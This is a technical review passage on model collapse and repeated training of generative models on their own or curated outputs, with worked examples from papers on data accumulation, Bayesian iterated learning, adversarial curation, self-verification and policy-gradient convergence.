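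The same argument works for the model with three answers at probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Two draws from it differ with probability 0.54. With 100 samples per generation, this falls to 0.20 after 100 generations. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a chain always ends with a single outcome, because an outcome that drops out of the samples can never return. Each outcome's probability of being the one that survives equals its original probability, so the correct answer, which started at 0.3, survives in 30 percent of runs.

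Dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes the variance estimate unbiased, so the expected variance stays at v. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still tends to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but the long-run trend depends on the average logarithm of that factor. If the factor were 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, one generation of each would multiply the variance by 0.75. The average logarithm of a random factor is below the logarithm of its average, which here is log 1 = 0. For the Gaussian, the average logarithm is about −1/n, so the logarithm of the variance decreases without limit.

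With n = 100, a typical run keeps about 36 percent of its variance after 100 generations and 0.004 percent after 1,000. The average over runs stays at 100 percent only because a few runs have very large variances. Maximum likelihood also biases the variance downward, so after 100 generations a typical run keeps about 13 percent and the average over runs is 37 percent.

The number of generations it takes for the spread to shrink grows in proportion to n, the number of samples per generation. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that after 4n·log(σ₀/(ab)) generations, where σ₀ is the original spread, the probability that the spread still exceeds a is below b. For example, with n = 100, the probability that the spread still exceeds a tenth of its original value is below 5 percent after about 2,100 generations. The bound is loose, since a typical run reaches a tenth of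 the original spread in about 460 generations.

### Replacing old data or keeping it

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares this scheme, in which new samples replace old ones, with one in which data accumulate, so that each generation trains on the original real data plus every batch generated since.

Estimating a mean illustrates the difference between replacing and accumulating data. Let m be the current estimate and e the sampling error of the newest batch, which averages m + e. Under replacement, the next estimate is m + e. Under accumulation, generation t has t − 1 older batches that average m and one new batch that averages m + e, so its estimate is m + e/t. If each batch has error variance V, the total error variance after t generations is tV with replacement and V(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²) with accumulation. The accumulation total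 never exceeds π²V/6, or about 1.645V.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues derive the expected error of repeated training for linear regression with d input features, T examples per batch and noise variance σ². The first model's expected squared error, excluding the unavoidable noise, is σ²d/(T − d − 1). With 10 features, 100 examples and noise variance 1, that is 0.11. After 100 generations, the error is 11.2 if each new batch replaces the earlier data and 0.18 if the batches accumulate. Their theorem assumes that the true relationship is linear, the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, all batches have the same size of at least d + 2 examples, and every generation uses the same inputs.

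Having more data explains only part of the advantage of accumulation. If generation t trains on t times as many samples, all from the latest model, the error grows like the logarithm of t. After 100 generations, the error is 5.2 times the original, compared with 1.6 times under accumulation.

Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extend the bound to a large family of statistical models, including logistic regression. They assume large samples, estimators that behave like averages, and inputs from a known distribution that no model has to learn. For a language model, the last assumption would correspond to fixed prompts.

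Accumulation also protects the variance. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates a result by Kazdan and colleagues that the expected variance of an accumulating Gaussian settles at sin(π/√n)/(π/√n) of its original value, or 98.4 percent when n = 100.

Small language models follow the same pattern. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models of 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data were synthetic. They trained each generation from new random weights. Test loss rose under replacement and stayed level or fell under accumulation. Replacement with a growing dataset gave losses in between. But in their image models, test loss rose slowly even with accumulation, and generated faces lost minor details such as glasses.

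### Holding the share of real data constant

Under accumulation, the real share of the data shrinks towards zero. Another scheme keeps that share fixed, so that every training set consists of a share s of samples from the latest model and a share 1 − s of fresh real data. For the fixed-variance Gaussian from the previous section, each generation then multiplies the inherited error in the mean by s and adds the error of a new batch. The error variance settles at 1/(1 − s²) times that of a single batch, or 1.33 times when half the data are synthetic and 5.3 times when 90 percent are.

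Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, give a condition for generative models trained by maximum likelihood. Let r be the number of synthetic examples per real one and γ the curvature of the training loss at the best model. Let w be the earth mover's distance between that model's outputs and the real data, and L the rate at which the curvature changes as the data move. Retraining is stable near the best model if

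r(1 + Lw/γ) < ½

A model that can match the real data exactly has w = 0, so the condition allows one synthetic example for every two real ones. It allows fewer synthetic examples when the model is less accurate.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The Gaussian above is stable at any finite ratio, and in Bertrand and colleagues' experiments an image model retrained on equal parts of real and synthetic faces kept its quality. The theorem also requires that the starting model be close to the best one, that each generation continue from the previous weights and find the nearest optimum, and that the curvature be positive in every direction. The curvature requirement rules out networks in which some combination of weights can change without affecting the output.

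### Chains of Bayesian learners

A maximum-likelihood learner chooses the distribution that best fits its data. Learners that also favour some hypotheses before seeing data behave differently, as cognitive scientists found when they studied how languages change from one generation to the next. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses a chain in which each learner starts with a prior, a probability for every hypothesis before any data arrive. The learner sees data from its predecessor, updates the prior to a posterior by Bayes' rule, samples one hypothesis from the posterior, and generates data from it for the next learner.

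If all learners have the same prior, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis converges to that hypothesis's prior probability. Suppose one learner's hypothesis h is drawn from the prior and its data d are generated from h. The pair (h, d) then follows the joint distribution of hypotheses and data. The next learner samples a hypothesis from the posterior, which is the distribution of h given d, so the new hypothesis also follows the prior. Griffiths and Kalish identify this process as Gibbs sampling, a standard algorithm for drawing from complicated distributions. The effect of the starting point fades as long as every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other.

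Their example has two languages, with a prior of 60 percent for the first. Suppose the languages agree on half of all objects, speakers err 5 percent of the time, and each learner hears one utterance. If the first learner speaks the second language, the next three speak the first with probabilities 0.36, 0.50 and 0.56, approaching the prior. With more data per learner, the probabilities would still converge to the prior, but more slowly.

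A learner who picks the most probable hypothesis, instead of sampling one, exaggerates the prior. With the same numbers, 95 percent of later learners speak the first language, and a prior of 90 percent gives the same result. A mild preference can therefore have the same long-run effect as a strong one.

The theorem predicts that in a self-consuming loop, the original data's influence fades and the learner's biases remain. Griffiths and Kalish define the prior as everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder for the learner to adopt. In a language model this would include the architecture, the optimizer and, if each generation is a fine-tuned copy of the same base model, the base model's tendencies. A long chain of such copies should drift back towards those tendencies, whatever the first fine-tuning set contained. If each generation instead continues from the previous one's weights,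 the learners no longer share a prior and the theorem does not apply.

Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) confirmed the prediction in people, with each participant learning a relationship between two quantities from the previous participant's answers. According to *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), the chains converged to increasing straight lines within four generations, whatever relationship they started with. The same paper reports similar dynamics in learners trained by gradient descent. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) cautions that neural networks are far from ideal Bayesian learners, and gradient training is arguably closer to picking the best hypothesis than to sampling one. If so, language models should amplify their biases rather than just return to them.

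### What counts as collapse

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early model collapse, in which a model loses information about rare events, from late collapse, in which its distribution bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variance. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, including any rise in test error, an error that grows without bound, vanishing variance, the loss of rare data and the appearance of invented data.

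Whether a result counts as collapse can depend on the definition. Alemohammad and colleagues reported that an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off, and they called this collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues define collapse as error that keeps growing, so they saw the same result as evidence that the model had avoided it.

Whether the Gaussian model collapses also depends on the definition of collapse. Shumailov and colleagues prove that with unbiased fits the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without bound. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this growth comes from the wandering mean, not the vanishing variance. Under maximum likelihood, which divides by n instead of n − 1 when estimating the variance, the steps of the mean shrink fast enough that its expected squared displacement levels off at the original variance. This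 change removes the collapse if collapse is defined as unbounded expected distance, but the variance vanishes with either estimator.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object that full replacement is unrealistic, since people don't delete existing internet data after training a model. This is persuasive for pretraining, the stage they have in mind. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, reviewed the published training data of the Llama, GPT and Phi models and found that developers reuse old data and add new material. They consider the most realistic scheme to be a fixed-size sample from everything accumulated so far. Schaeffer and colleagues say that test loss appears to stabilize in this case, though this had not been proved when they wrote.

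The objection is weaker for training methods used after pretraining. Policy gradient methods discard their samples after a few steps, and some forms of self-training replace each round's outputs with the next round's. But these methods usually include a verifier, which the exact models in this section leave out.

Schaeffer and colleagues also calculate how long it takes for a distribution over separate outcomes to shrink to a single outcome. The expected number of generations is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy of the original distribution. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before this happened. The entropy factor cannot be right for distributions with very many outcomes. Each sample copies one from the previous generation, so all the samples can be traced back to a common ancestor. On average, this takes at most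 about twice as many generations as there are samples, however many outcomes there were originally. Even with this limit, the process could still take trillions of generations.

Rare outcomes disappear much sooner. An outcome expected to appear once in a dataset has about a 37 percent chance of being missing from the next, however large the dataset is. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this part of the concern. They expect real tail data to be lost but think it is unclear how much will be lost and how quickly.

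The best-known experiments on language models do not settle the matter, partly because they generated text with beam search instead of plain sampling. Beam search looks for high-probability continuations, so it favours common outputs from the start. Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned OPT-125m, a model with 125 million parameters, on its own continuations of Wikipedia passages. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 20 to 28 points from a starting value of 34 when no real data was kept. It rose only slightly when each generation kept 10 percent of the original data.

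Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, trained a model of about 10 million parameters from scratch on logical expressions for 50 generations. Under full replacement, the model produced only a single expression by generation 39. Adding fresh real data slowed the loss of diversity but did not stop it. They sampled at a temperature of 0.8, which raises each token's probability to the power 1.25 and rescales. With perfect fits and unlimited data, ten generations of this would turn odds of 2 to 1 between two tokens into more than 600 to 1, so the sampling method could account for much of the collapse. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that replacement also raised the test loss at a temperature of 1, though more slowly than at 0.3, so the sampling method cannot be the whole explanation in general.

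### Biased selection and networks of models

Accumulating data preserves variance only if new batches are as varied as the unfiltered outputs of the model that produced them. Qiao and colleagues study hospitals and banks that check synthetic data against their own small, unrepresentative records. They model the check as keeping the samples closest to a target point. The mean of the accumulated data then moves to the target and the variance tends to zero, even though the real data stay in the training set.

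When each generation's outputs are added to the pool, sampling error removes about 1/(nt²) of the pool's variance in generation t, and these losses have a finite sum. A filter that reduces the variance of every new batch by a fraction c removes about c/t of the pool's variance, because the batch is 1/t of the pool. The sum of these losses grows like c·log t, leaving roughly t^(−c) of the original variance. With c = 0.5, a tenth remains after 100 generations. Larger batches do not help, because the loss from filtering does not depend on the batch size n. Qiao and colleagues propose that institutions build a shared reference distribution without exchanging raw records, which reduced the loss of diversity in their experiments.

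Models also train on one another's outputs. Suppose two developers have real data with means of 0 and 1, and each trains its model on equal parts of its own real data and the other model's outputs. The models' means settle at 1/3 and 2/3, a third of the original distance apart. In *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026) prove a general version of this effect for networks of any shape. They multiply the share of synthetic data that each model receives from each other model by a factor for how strongly the receiving model's retraining amplifies errors in those data. If the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix is below 1, the network returns to its fixed point after a small disturbance. The condition fails if errors grow on average around any closed loop of models. The analysis assumes that a fixed point exists.

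Training on each other's outputs can also help models. Vu and colleagues consider developers who share public data but also have private data. In their regression model, a developer whose data contain no information about some feature can learn its effect from the other models' outputs, and under some conditions the bias of every model vanishes. The models also become more alike. Vu and colleagues found both effects in experiments on language models.

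*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) shows that a model collapses exactly when some of its training data can be traced back, directly or through other models, to a model without a stable source. A model trained only on synthetic text can therefore avoid collapse if the model that generates the text is itself anchored in real data. A model trained partly on real data can still collapse. In the mean-estimation example, the error variance of a model trained only on its own latest outputs grows by V every generation. A second model that takes half its data from the first inherits a quarter of that error variance, so its own error variance also grows without limit, even if the other half of its data is real.

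## Models of repeated training on selected outputs

When a model is trained repeatedly on its own unfiltered outputs, all change comes from sampling error. Selection shifts the model toward the kind of output selected, even with unlimited samples. For example, users of the image generator Midjourney get four pictures for each request and choose one to enlarge, and the dataset JourneyDB contains only the enlarged pictures. A model trained on JourneyDB therefore learns from an earlier model's outputs that people selected.

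### Exponential reweighting

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, give a simple model of such picking. In round t the model pₜ produces K candidates, and a curator picks candidate x with a probability proportional to exp(r(x)), where r(x) is its reward. The next model fits the picks exactly. One round therefore multiplies the probability of x by the average of

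K·exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + the sum of exp(r) over the other K − 1 candidates)

When K is large, the denominator divided by K is close to the average of exp(r) under the current model, whichever candidates happen to turn up. In the many-candidate limit the update is

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x)·exp(r(x)) / E[exp(r)]

The denominator is the same for every output, so t rounds multiply the original probability p₀(x) by exp(t·r(x)) and rescale.

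Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually aims for a policy π that maximizes E[r] − β·KL(π, p₀), the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let π* be the distribution proportional to p₀(x)·exp(r(x)/β). Substituting it turns the objective into a constant minus β·KL(π, π*), which is largest when π equals π*. Setting β = 1/t gives exactly the distribution after t rounds of curation. Picking and refitting thus ends where KL-regularized reward maximization ends, although the training code never computes a reward. The penalty weakens with every round, so the number of rounds does the regularizing. (GRPO leads to a related recursion, in which the reward advantage depends on the current success rate.)

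Suppose an output starts with a share of 10 percent and has a reward advantage of ln 2 over everything else. Each round doubles its odds, which start at 1 to 9. They are 8 to 9 after three rounds and 1,024 to 9 after ten.

| Scheme | Start | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many candidates | 10% | 18% | 47% | 99% | 100% |
| Two candidates | 10% | 13% | 21% | 73% | 100% |
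| Many candidates, half of each training set from the original distribution | 10% | 14% | 20% | 25% | 25% |

A small K slows the process because one round can multiply a probability by at most K.

In the many-candidate limit, the average of exp(r) rises each round by the variance of exp(r) divided by that average. In the example, the average goes from 1.1 to 1.18 in the first round. Ferbach and colleagues prove a similar lower bound on the increase for any K of at least 2. Since the average cannot exceed the maximum of exp(r), the increases have a finite sum, so the variance must shrink to zero. The variance can still grow in some rounds. In the example, it grows from 0.09 to 0.25 over the first three rounds, as the favoured output's probability rises towards one half, and is below 0.01 after ten rounds.

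The loop converges to the original distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward, provided they had some probability at the start. Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original ratio. A pass-or-fail check is equivalent to a reward of minus infinity for wrong answers, so rejection sampling reaches this limit in one round. With finite samples, however, the proportions of tied outputs drift as in an unfiltered loop until one output remains, because selection doesn't favor any of them.

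Ferbach and colleagues retrained an image model for ten rounds on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, keeping 2,500 of every 50,000 generated images. When the reward was a classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the model ended up producing almost only airplanes. A second reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it chose. This reward doesn't specify a class, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the classes' shares of the generated images became steadily more unequal.

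### What real data changes

Now let every training set contain a share s of curated outputs and a share 1 − s from a fixed reference distribution, such as real data. With s = ½, the favoured output's share a stops changing when a = 0.05 + a/(1 + a), which gives 25 percent. With s = 0.9 it settles at 82 percent. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, give the general end state for many candidates, which is

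(1 − s)·p_ref(x)·Z / (Z − s·exp(r(x)))

where p_ref is the reference distribution and Z is the average of exp(r) at the end state. Reference data therefore leave every output in place and turn a takeover into a tilt.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that, if the loop starts at the reference distribution, the average of exp(r) stays above its reference value. They also bound how far the model can move from the reference when s is below 1/K. Selection multiplies a probability by at most K, so if no output exceeds M times its reference probability in one round, none exceeds (1 − s) + sKM times its reference probability in the next. With four candidates (K = 4) and a curated share of 20 percent (s = 0.2), no output ever exceeds 4 times its reference probability. In their image experiment, training on one curated picture for every two real ones kept the class shares roughly equal, while the reward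 rose and then levelled off.

The same paper loosens the limit that Bertrand and colleagues set on the ratio of synthetic to real data when training without selection. The new condition allows any ratio for a model that can match the real data exactly.

### Verification as a guard against collapse

A verifier can also keep repeated training from drifting when no fresh real data arrive. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses this for linear regression. The verifier has an imperfect estimate of the true coefficients, given as a centre and a radius, and accepts a synthetic data point if it lies close enough to what the centre predicts. The next model is fitted to the accepted points.

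Suppose a model estimates one coefficient whose true value is 0, and the verifier's centre is 0.2. The model generates points around its estimate with a noise variance of 1, and the verifier accepts those within 1 of its centre. Over successive rounds of training, an estimate that starts at −0.5 moves to about 0.00, then 0.14, then 0.18, and converges to 0.20. Its error is almost zero after the first round, then grows towards the verifier's error of 0.2.

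Near the centre, each round multiplies the distance to it by about 0.29. A looser verifier that accepts points within 2 gives a factor of 0.77, so the model converges to the same place more slowly. This agrees with the general result of Yi and colleagues that selectivity affects how fast the model converges but not where. The shrinking also protects against collapse, because only 29 percent of each sampling error remains after the next round, whereas in an unfiltered loop the whole error stays in the model permanently. In the long run, the verifier's centre plays the same role as the prior in chains of Bayesian learners.

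For a single round of retraining, Yi and colleagues split the error into sampling noise, which more synthetic data reduces, and an error that depends on the verifier's bias and the quality of the starting model. Filtering helps when it reduces variance more than it increases bias. In one experiment, they trained a small image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered outputs. Its digits became about as sharp as those from a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Retraining without the filter destroyed the digits.

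The regression result covers only part of what researchers mean by collapse. In that setting, retraining updates the coefficients but not the noise level, so the model cannot lose variety. When the model also learns its own spread, filtering can still remove variety, as in Qiao and colleagues' work.

### Hostile and divided curators

Some curators may want to damage the model. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform. If a fraction φ of the picks follow a hostile reward q instead of the users' reward r, then in the many-candidate limit one round changes the average of exp(r) by

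(1 − φ)·Var(exp(r)) / E[exp(r)] + φ·Cov(exp(r), exp(q)) / E[exp(q)]

Wei and Zhang prove bounds with the same two ingredients for any K. The users' average reward cannot fall if the covariance is zero or positive. This guarantee no longer holds when the covariance is negative, though the reward may still rise.

Suppose the hostile curators reverse the earlier preference and favour everything else by ln 2. If their share of the picks, φ, is below one third, the users' favourite still takes over completely, even though the covariance is negative throughout. Between one third and two thirds, the favourite settles at a share of 2 − 3φ, which is 80 percent when hostile curators make 40 percent of the picks. Above two thirds, it disappears. With only two candidates per choice, there is no middle range, and the favourite takes over completely if hostile curators make less than half of the picks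 and disappears if they make more.

An attacker who chooses which preference labels to flip can do more damage than one with a fixed opposite taste. In experiments on CIFAR-10, Wei and Zhang flipped 20 percent of the preference labels. When they chose the flips for maximum effect, the model came to produce mostly the classes that users liked least. Random flips left a fair share of the favoured classes, though results varied a lot between runs. Adding real data moved the class shares back towards those of the real data, but not towards what users wanted. Real data therefore do not protect users whose preferences differ from the reference distribution. Filtering out unusual picks can remove the honest preferences of minorities.

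The same arithmetic applies to honest people who disagree. In the many-candidate limit, two equal groups with opposite tastes keep each group's favourite at 50 percent, whatever the starting shares. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) studies loops with such mixed preferences and uses a reference distribution to stabilize the loops.

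The outcome changes when the groups select one after the other. In *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2025), a developer first filters the outputs used for training, and the public then decides which of the released model's outputs survive online. If the two share favourites, only those remain in the long run. If they share none, the developer's favourites survive, and the public chooses only among them.

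The developer's advantage depends on how the public's choices enter the model. The analysis sets the next model equal to the developer's selection. If both selections acted in full on every training set, each round in the many-candidate limit would multiply an output's probability by the exponential of its summed rewards, and the order of the selections would not matter. An output with a reward of 0.6 for each side would then gain probability relative to one with a reward of 1 for the developer and 0 for the public.

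Falahati and colleagues also prove that when the two sides' favourites differ, no such sequential process can keep both favourites, give both sides equal influence and reach the same end point from every starting point. The two equal groups above achieve all three, but there each pick comes from one person rather than passing through two filters.

### Curation of interacting models

Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, study two models that train on each other's outputs as well as on real and curated data. Enough real data in both training sets guarantees a single stable point, by a contraction argument like the one for a single model. However, more curation of one model can lower that model's own reward at the stable point.

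Suppose the curators of a captioning model's outputs prefer accurate captions, and the ones they pick also happen to be less detailed. Each round of curation adds 1 to the captions' accuracy score and subtracts 1 from their detail score. An image model trained on these captions learns to draw vaguer pictures, which are harder to caption well. As a result, the next detail score is half the current one minus 1, and the next accuracy score is 1 plus 0.8 times the current detail score. Detail falls from −1 to −1.5 and then −1.75, approaching −2. Accuracy starts at 1, then falls to 0.2, −0.2 and −0.4, approaching −0.6. Both scores would stay at 0 without curation, so selecting for accuracy has made the captions less accurate.

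Zhang and colleagues give their own numerical example of the same reversal, but its coupling is so strong that repeated full refitting would move away from the stable point, and only small gradient steps would reach it. Their experiments are better evidence that the effect can occur in a loop that converges. They trained two image models on CIFAR-10, one curated for warm colours and the other for cool ones, with half of each training set real. Extra curated pictures raised the warm model's reward when at most 30 percent of its synthetic data came from the cool model. With a larger share, the extra pictures lowered the reward, because many of them came from a model that favoured the opposite colours.

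### Preferences that shift with exposure

People's tastes may also change as they get used to a model's outputs. Wei and colleagues represent the curators' taste as a list of weights on features of the outputs. After each round, the weights move part of the way towards the average features of the model's current outputs.

Without reference data, every output is a possible end state, in which the model produces only that output and the curators prefer it. If the outputs have distinct features, the process converges to each of these end states from any nearby starting point. For example, with two outputs whose features are unrelated and curators whose taste adapts fully each round, the reward of each output equals its current share. An output that starts at 55 percent then passes 99 percent after nine rounds, while the share of one that starts at 45 percent falls toward zero.

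With enough reference data, training has only one possible end state. In the two-output example, if the reference data are split evenly between the outputs, a curated share below two thirds guarantees this. The general theorem has a much stricter condition, which depends on τ, a measure of how sharply curators distinguish between rewards. For τ = 1, the value in the example, the theorem requires a curated share below 0.3 percent.

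Wei and colleagues tested the prediction with image models at τ = 5. Without reference data, the model produced more than 95 percent airplanes after 20 rounds if the curators initially favoured airplanes, and it moved towards cats if they initially favoured cats. With 90 percent real data, the classes stayed close to equal in both cases. But at τ = 5 the theorem applies only to curated shares up to about one part in ten billion, far below the 10 percent used here. The curators' taste also moved by only 1 percent of the remaining distance each round, leaving over 80 percent of the initial taste after 20 rounds. The experiment shows that a large share of real data keeps the outputs varied, but it ended too early to show the two groups' tastes converging.

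Reference data does not have to match the real distribution. Wei and colleagues compute the lowest-cost mixture that keeps chosen classes above a minimum share. In their test, a designed mixture that made up a third of each training set kept four protected classes above 8 percent. Evenly distributed data that made up half of each set had a slightly lower cost but left all four classes below 8 percent.

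### When the model selects its own outputs

In the models discussed so far, selection adds outside information, but *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) models the training of a language model that grades its own answers. For each problem, the language model writes 16 answers and scores them. The procedure drops the low-scoring answers and fine-tunes the model on the remaining answer to which the model gives the highest probability per token.

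The theory follows two quantities. The solver uncertainty S is the average negative log-probability of an ordinary sampled answer, and the verifier uncertainty V is the same average for the selected answers. Sun and colleagues assume that the gap between them, G = S − V, drives both down:

dS/dt = −α(kG − b)  and  dV/dt = −β(kG − b)

The variable t counts epochs, and the solver improves faster because α is larger than β. Subtracting one equation from the other gives dG/dt = −(α − β)(kG − b). The gap therefore decays exponentially towards b/k, and S and V approach their limits at the same rate. In the limit, S has fallen from its starting value by α/(α − β) times the total decrease in the gap.

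In an example with α = 2, β = 1, k = 1 and b = 0, the solver's uncertainty starts at 1.0 and the verifier's at 0.8. The solver's uncertainty falls twice as fast. After one epoch the values are about 0.75 and 0.67, and both end at 0.6, after total drops of 0.4 and 0.2. If b were 0.05, training would stop with a gap of 0.05, at 0.70 and 0.65.

The limit is very sensitive to the coefficients. With β = 1.5 both uncertainties would end at 0.2, and with β = 1.8 they would end at −1, which is impossible for a negative log-probability of text. The equations also imply that a solver that starts out worse can end up better. Raising the solver's starting uncertainty to 1.2, with the verifier still at 0.8, lowers the common limit from 0.6 to 0.4. The equations are therefore better suited to describing one run than to comparing models.

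Sun and colleagues trained four models with roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters for ten epochs, mainly on two sets of mathematics problems, the harder MATH and the easier GSM8K. Exponential curves described the measured uncertainties well, explaining more than 90 percent of their variation. Phi-4-mini's accuracy on the training problems rose from 30 to 45 percent on MATH and from 73 to 89 percent on GSM8K. In a separate comparison of 1-billion-parameter models, one that had already gone through reinforcement learning had the least room to improve.

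A good fit is weak evidence for the mechanism, because an exponential with a free starting point, rate and limit can fit almost any curve that falls and flattens out. Sun and colleagues call their approach phenomenological and do not derive the equations from the training procedure. They suggest fitting the first few epochs to decide how long to train. Using that early fit to predict the later epochs would be a harder test than fitting all ten epochs.

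They also replaced some of the selected answers with answers from the much larger model DeepSeek-V3. The theory predicts that the total amount of outside data matters but its timing does not. Compared with self-training alone, the outside answers raised MATH scores by 1.2 percentage points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, they barely changed Phi-4-mini's score and lowered Llama-3.2-3B's by 0.8 points. Llama-3.2-3B scored 53.5 percent on MATH when the outside answers were used in the first epoch and 51.3 percent when they were used in the eighth. That 2.2-point difference is small compared with the total improvement from training, but it is well over half of the gain from the outside data.

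### Falling uncertainty and rising accuracy

The equations describe uncertainty, and a model can become more certain of wrong answers. In the three-answer model, the answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and suppose the second is correct. If the model's own scores do not rule out the first answer, the procedure nearly always selects that answer because it is the most probable. Training on it reduces the uncertainty from 0.90 to zero and the accuracy from 30 percent to zero. The method itself causes part of the fall in uncertainty, because it selects answers for their high probability and then makes them more probable.

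Sun and colleagues respond by reporting the correlation between solver uncertainty and accuracy for each model and dataset. On the mathematics problems, it lies between −0.90 and −0.99 for three of the four models. For the fourth, Phi-3.5-mini, it is similar on GSM8K but about +0.17 on MATH, so falling uncertainty there is not evidence of rising accuracy. Even the strong correlations should be interpreted cautiously, because any two quantities that move steadily in one direction during a run will correlate strongly, even if they are unrelated.

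Sun and colleagues' training curves show clearer failures. When the model graded answers as true or false, Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-3-mini lost accuracy on MATH after several epochs while their uncertainty kept falling. Sun and colleagues suggest that the selected answers included confident mistakes. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, the selected answers became less accurate during training and after eight epochs were less accurate than ordinary samples, although the gap in uncertainty still favoured the verifier by construction.

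Self-selection can therefore raise accuracy only where the model already gives correct answers higher scores and probabilities, and formal guarantees for this kind of sharpening depend on the base model's coverage. After training, the models' answers were also somewhat less varied. The models were more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts but slightly less likely to solve it in many. Sun and colleagues think this loss of variety may be why self-improvement levels off.

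## Equations for policy-gradient training

The general convergence proof for policy gradient does not rule out ending at a poor policy. There is a stronger result for tabular problems, in which the policy has a separate parameter for every action in every state, so learning in one state does not alter behaviour in another. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that policy gradient converges to the best possible policy in these problems if the probabilities come from logits, as in the three-answer example. The theorem assumes exact gradients, a small enough step size and training episodes that can start in any state. It does not bound how long convergence takes.

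### How fast a table learns

For a single prompt with K possible answers, each answer a has probability π(a) and a reward r(a) between 0 and 1. The gradient of the expected reward J with respect to the logit of a is π(a)(r(a) − J). Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that the norm of the full gradient is at least π(a\*)(r(a\*) − J), where a\* is the best answer. The gradient can therefore be zero only if the policy is already optimal or the best answer has probability zero.

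With exact gradients, the best answer's probability never falls to zero, and the shortfall r(a\*) − J after t steps is at most a constant divided by t. If all K answers start equally likely, the constant is 5K², so with ten answers the shortfall is at most 0.01 after 50,000 steps. Mei and colleagues also prove that, in the long run, the shortfall cannot shrink faster than in proportion to 1/t.

The constant can be much worse from an uneven start. In an example from the same paper, three answers have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. From starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, policy gradient gets close to the optimum within 100 steps. With the first two probabilities swapped, it takes more than 7,000 steps to move away from the second answer. J is then 0.15 at the start, and the second answer's logit rises more than four times as fast as the first's, because the policy gives the second answer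 five times the probability. Once the second answer dominates, J is near 0.9. The first answer then has an advantage of only about 0.1, and the gradient multiplies this by that answer's tiny probability.

An entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading probability across answers, speeds up convergence. Mei and colleagues prove that the policy then converges exponentially fast, but to a different limit, in which each answer's probability is proportional to exp(r(a)/τ), where τ is the strength of the bonus. With τ = 0.1, the three answers in the example end with probabilities of about 0.73, 0.27 and 0.0001.

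In problems with many states, training must also reach the states that matter. Agarwal and colleagues measure how difficult this is with the distribution-mismatch coefficient, which is the largest ratio, across all states, of the share of time the best policy spends in a state to the probability that training starts there. For the gradient methods they analyse, the number of steps needed for their guarantee grows with the square of this coefficient.

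They show with a chain of H + 2 states that some such dependence is unavoidable. Each state offers four actions, and the only reward is at the far end. If the policy gives the correct action a probability below one quarter in every state, then for H = 600 the gradient's norm is below 10⁻⁷¹, even though the policy's value is at least 75 below the optimum. Many higher derivatives are just as negligible, so methods that use curvature do not help. Algorithms that explore deliberately, however, can solve the chain with a moderate number of samples.

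Even when training includes starts from every state, softmax policy gradient can converge extremely slowly. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), a survey, reports problems in which it takes at least exponential time just to bring the shortfall below a constant.

For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the text so far, and training starts only from prompts. Every state partway through an answer therefore has a starting probability of zero, so the coefficient is infinite and the bounds give no guarantee. Training depends instead on how often the model's own samples reach the states that good answers pass through, and therefore on the base model's coverage.

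### The cost of generating one's own data

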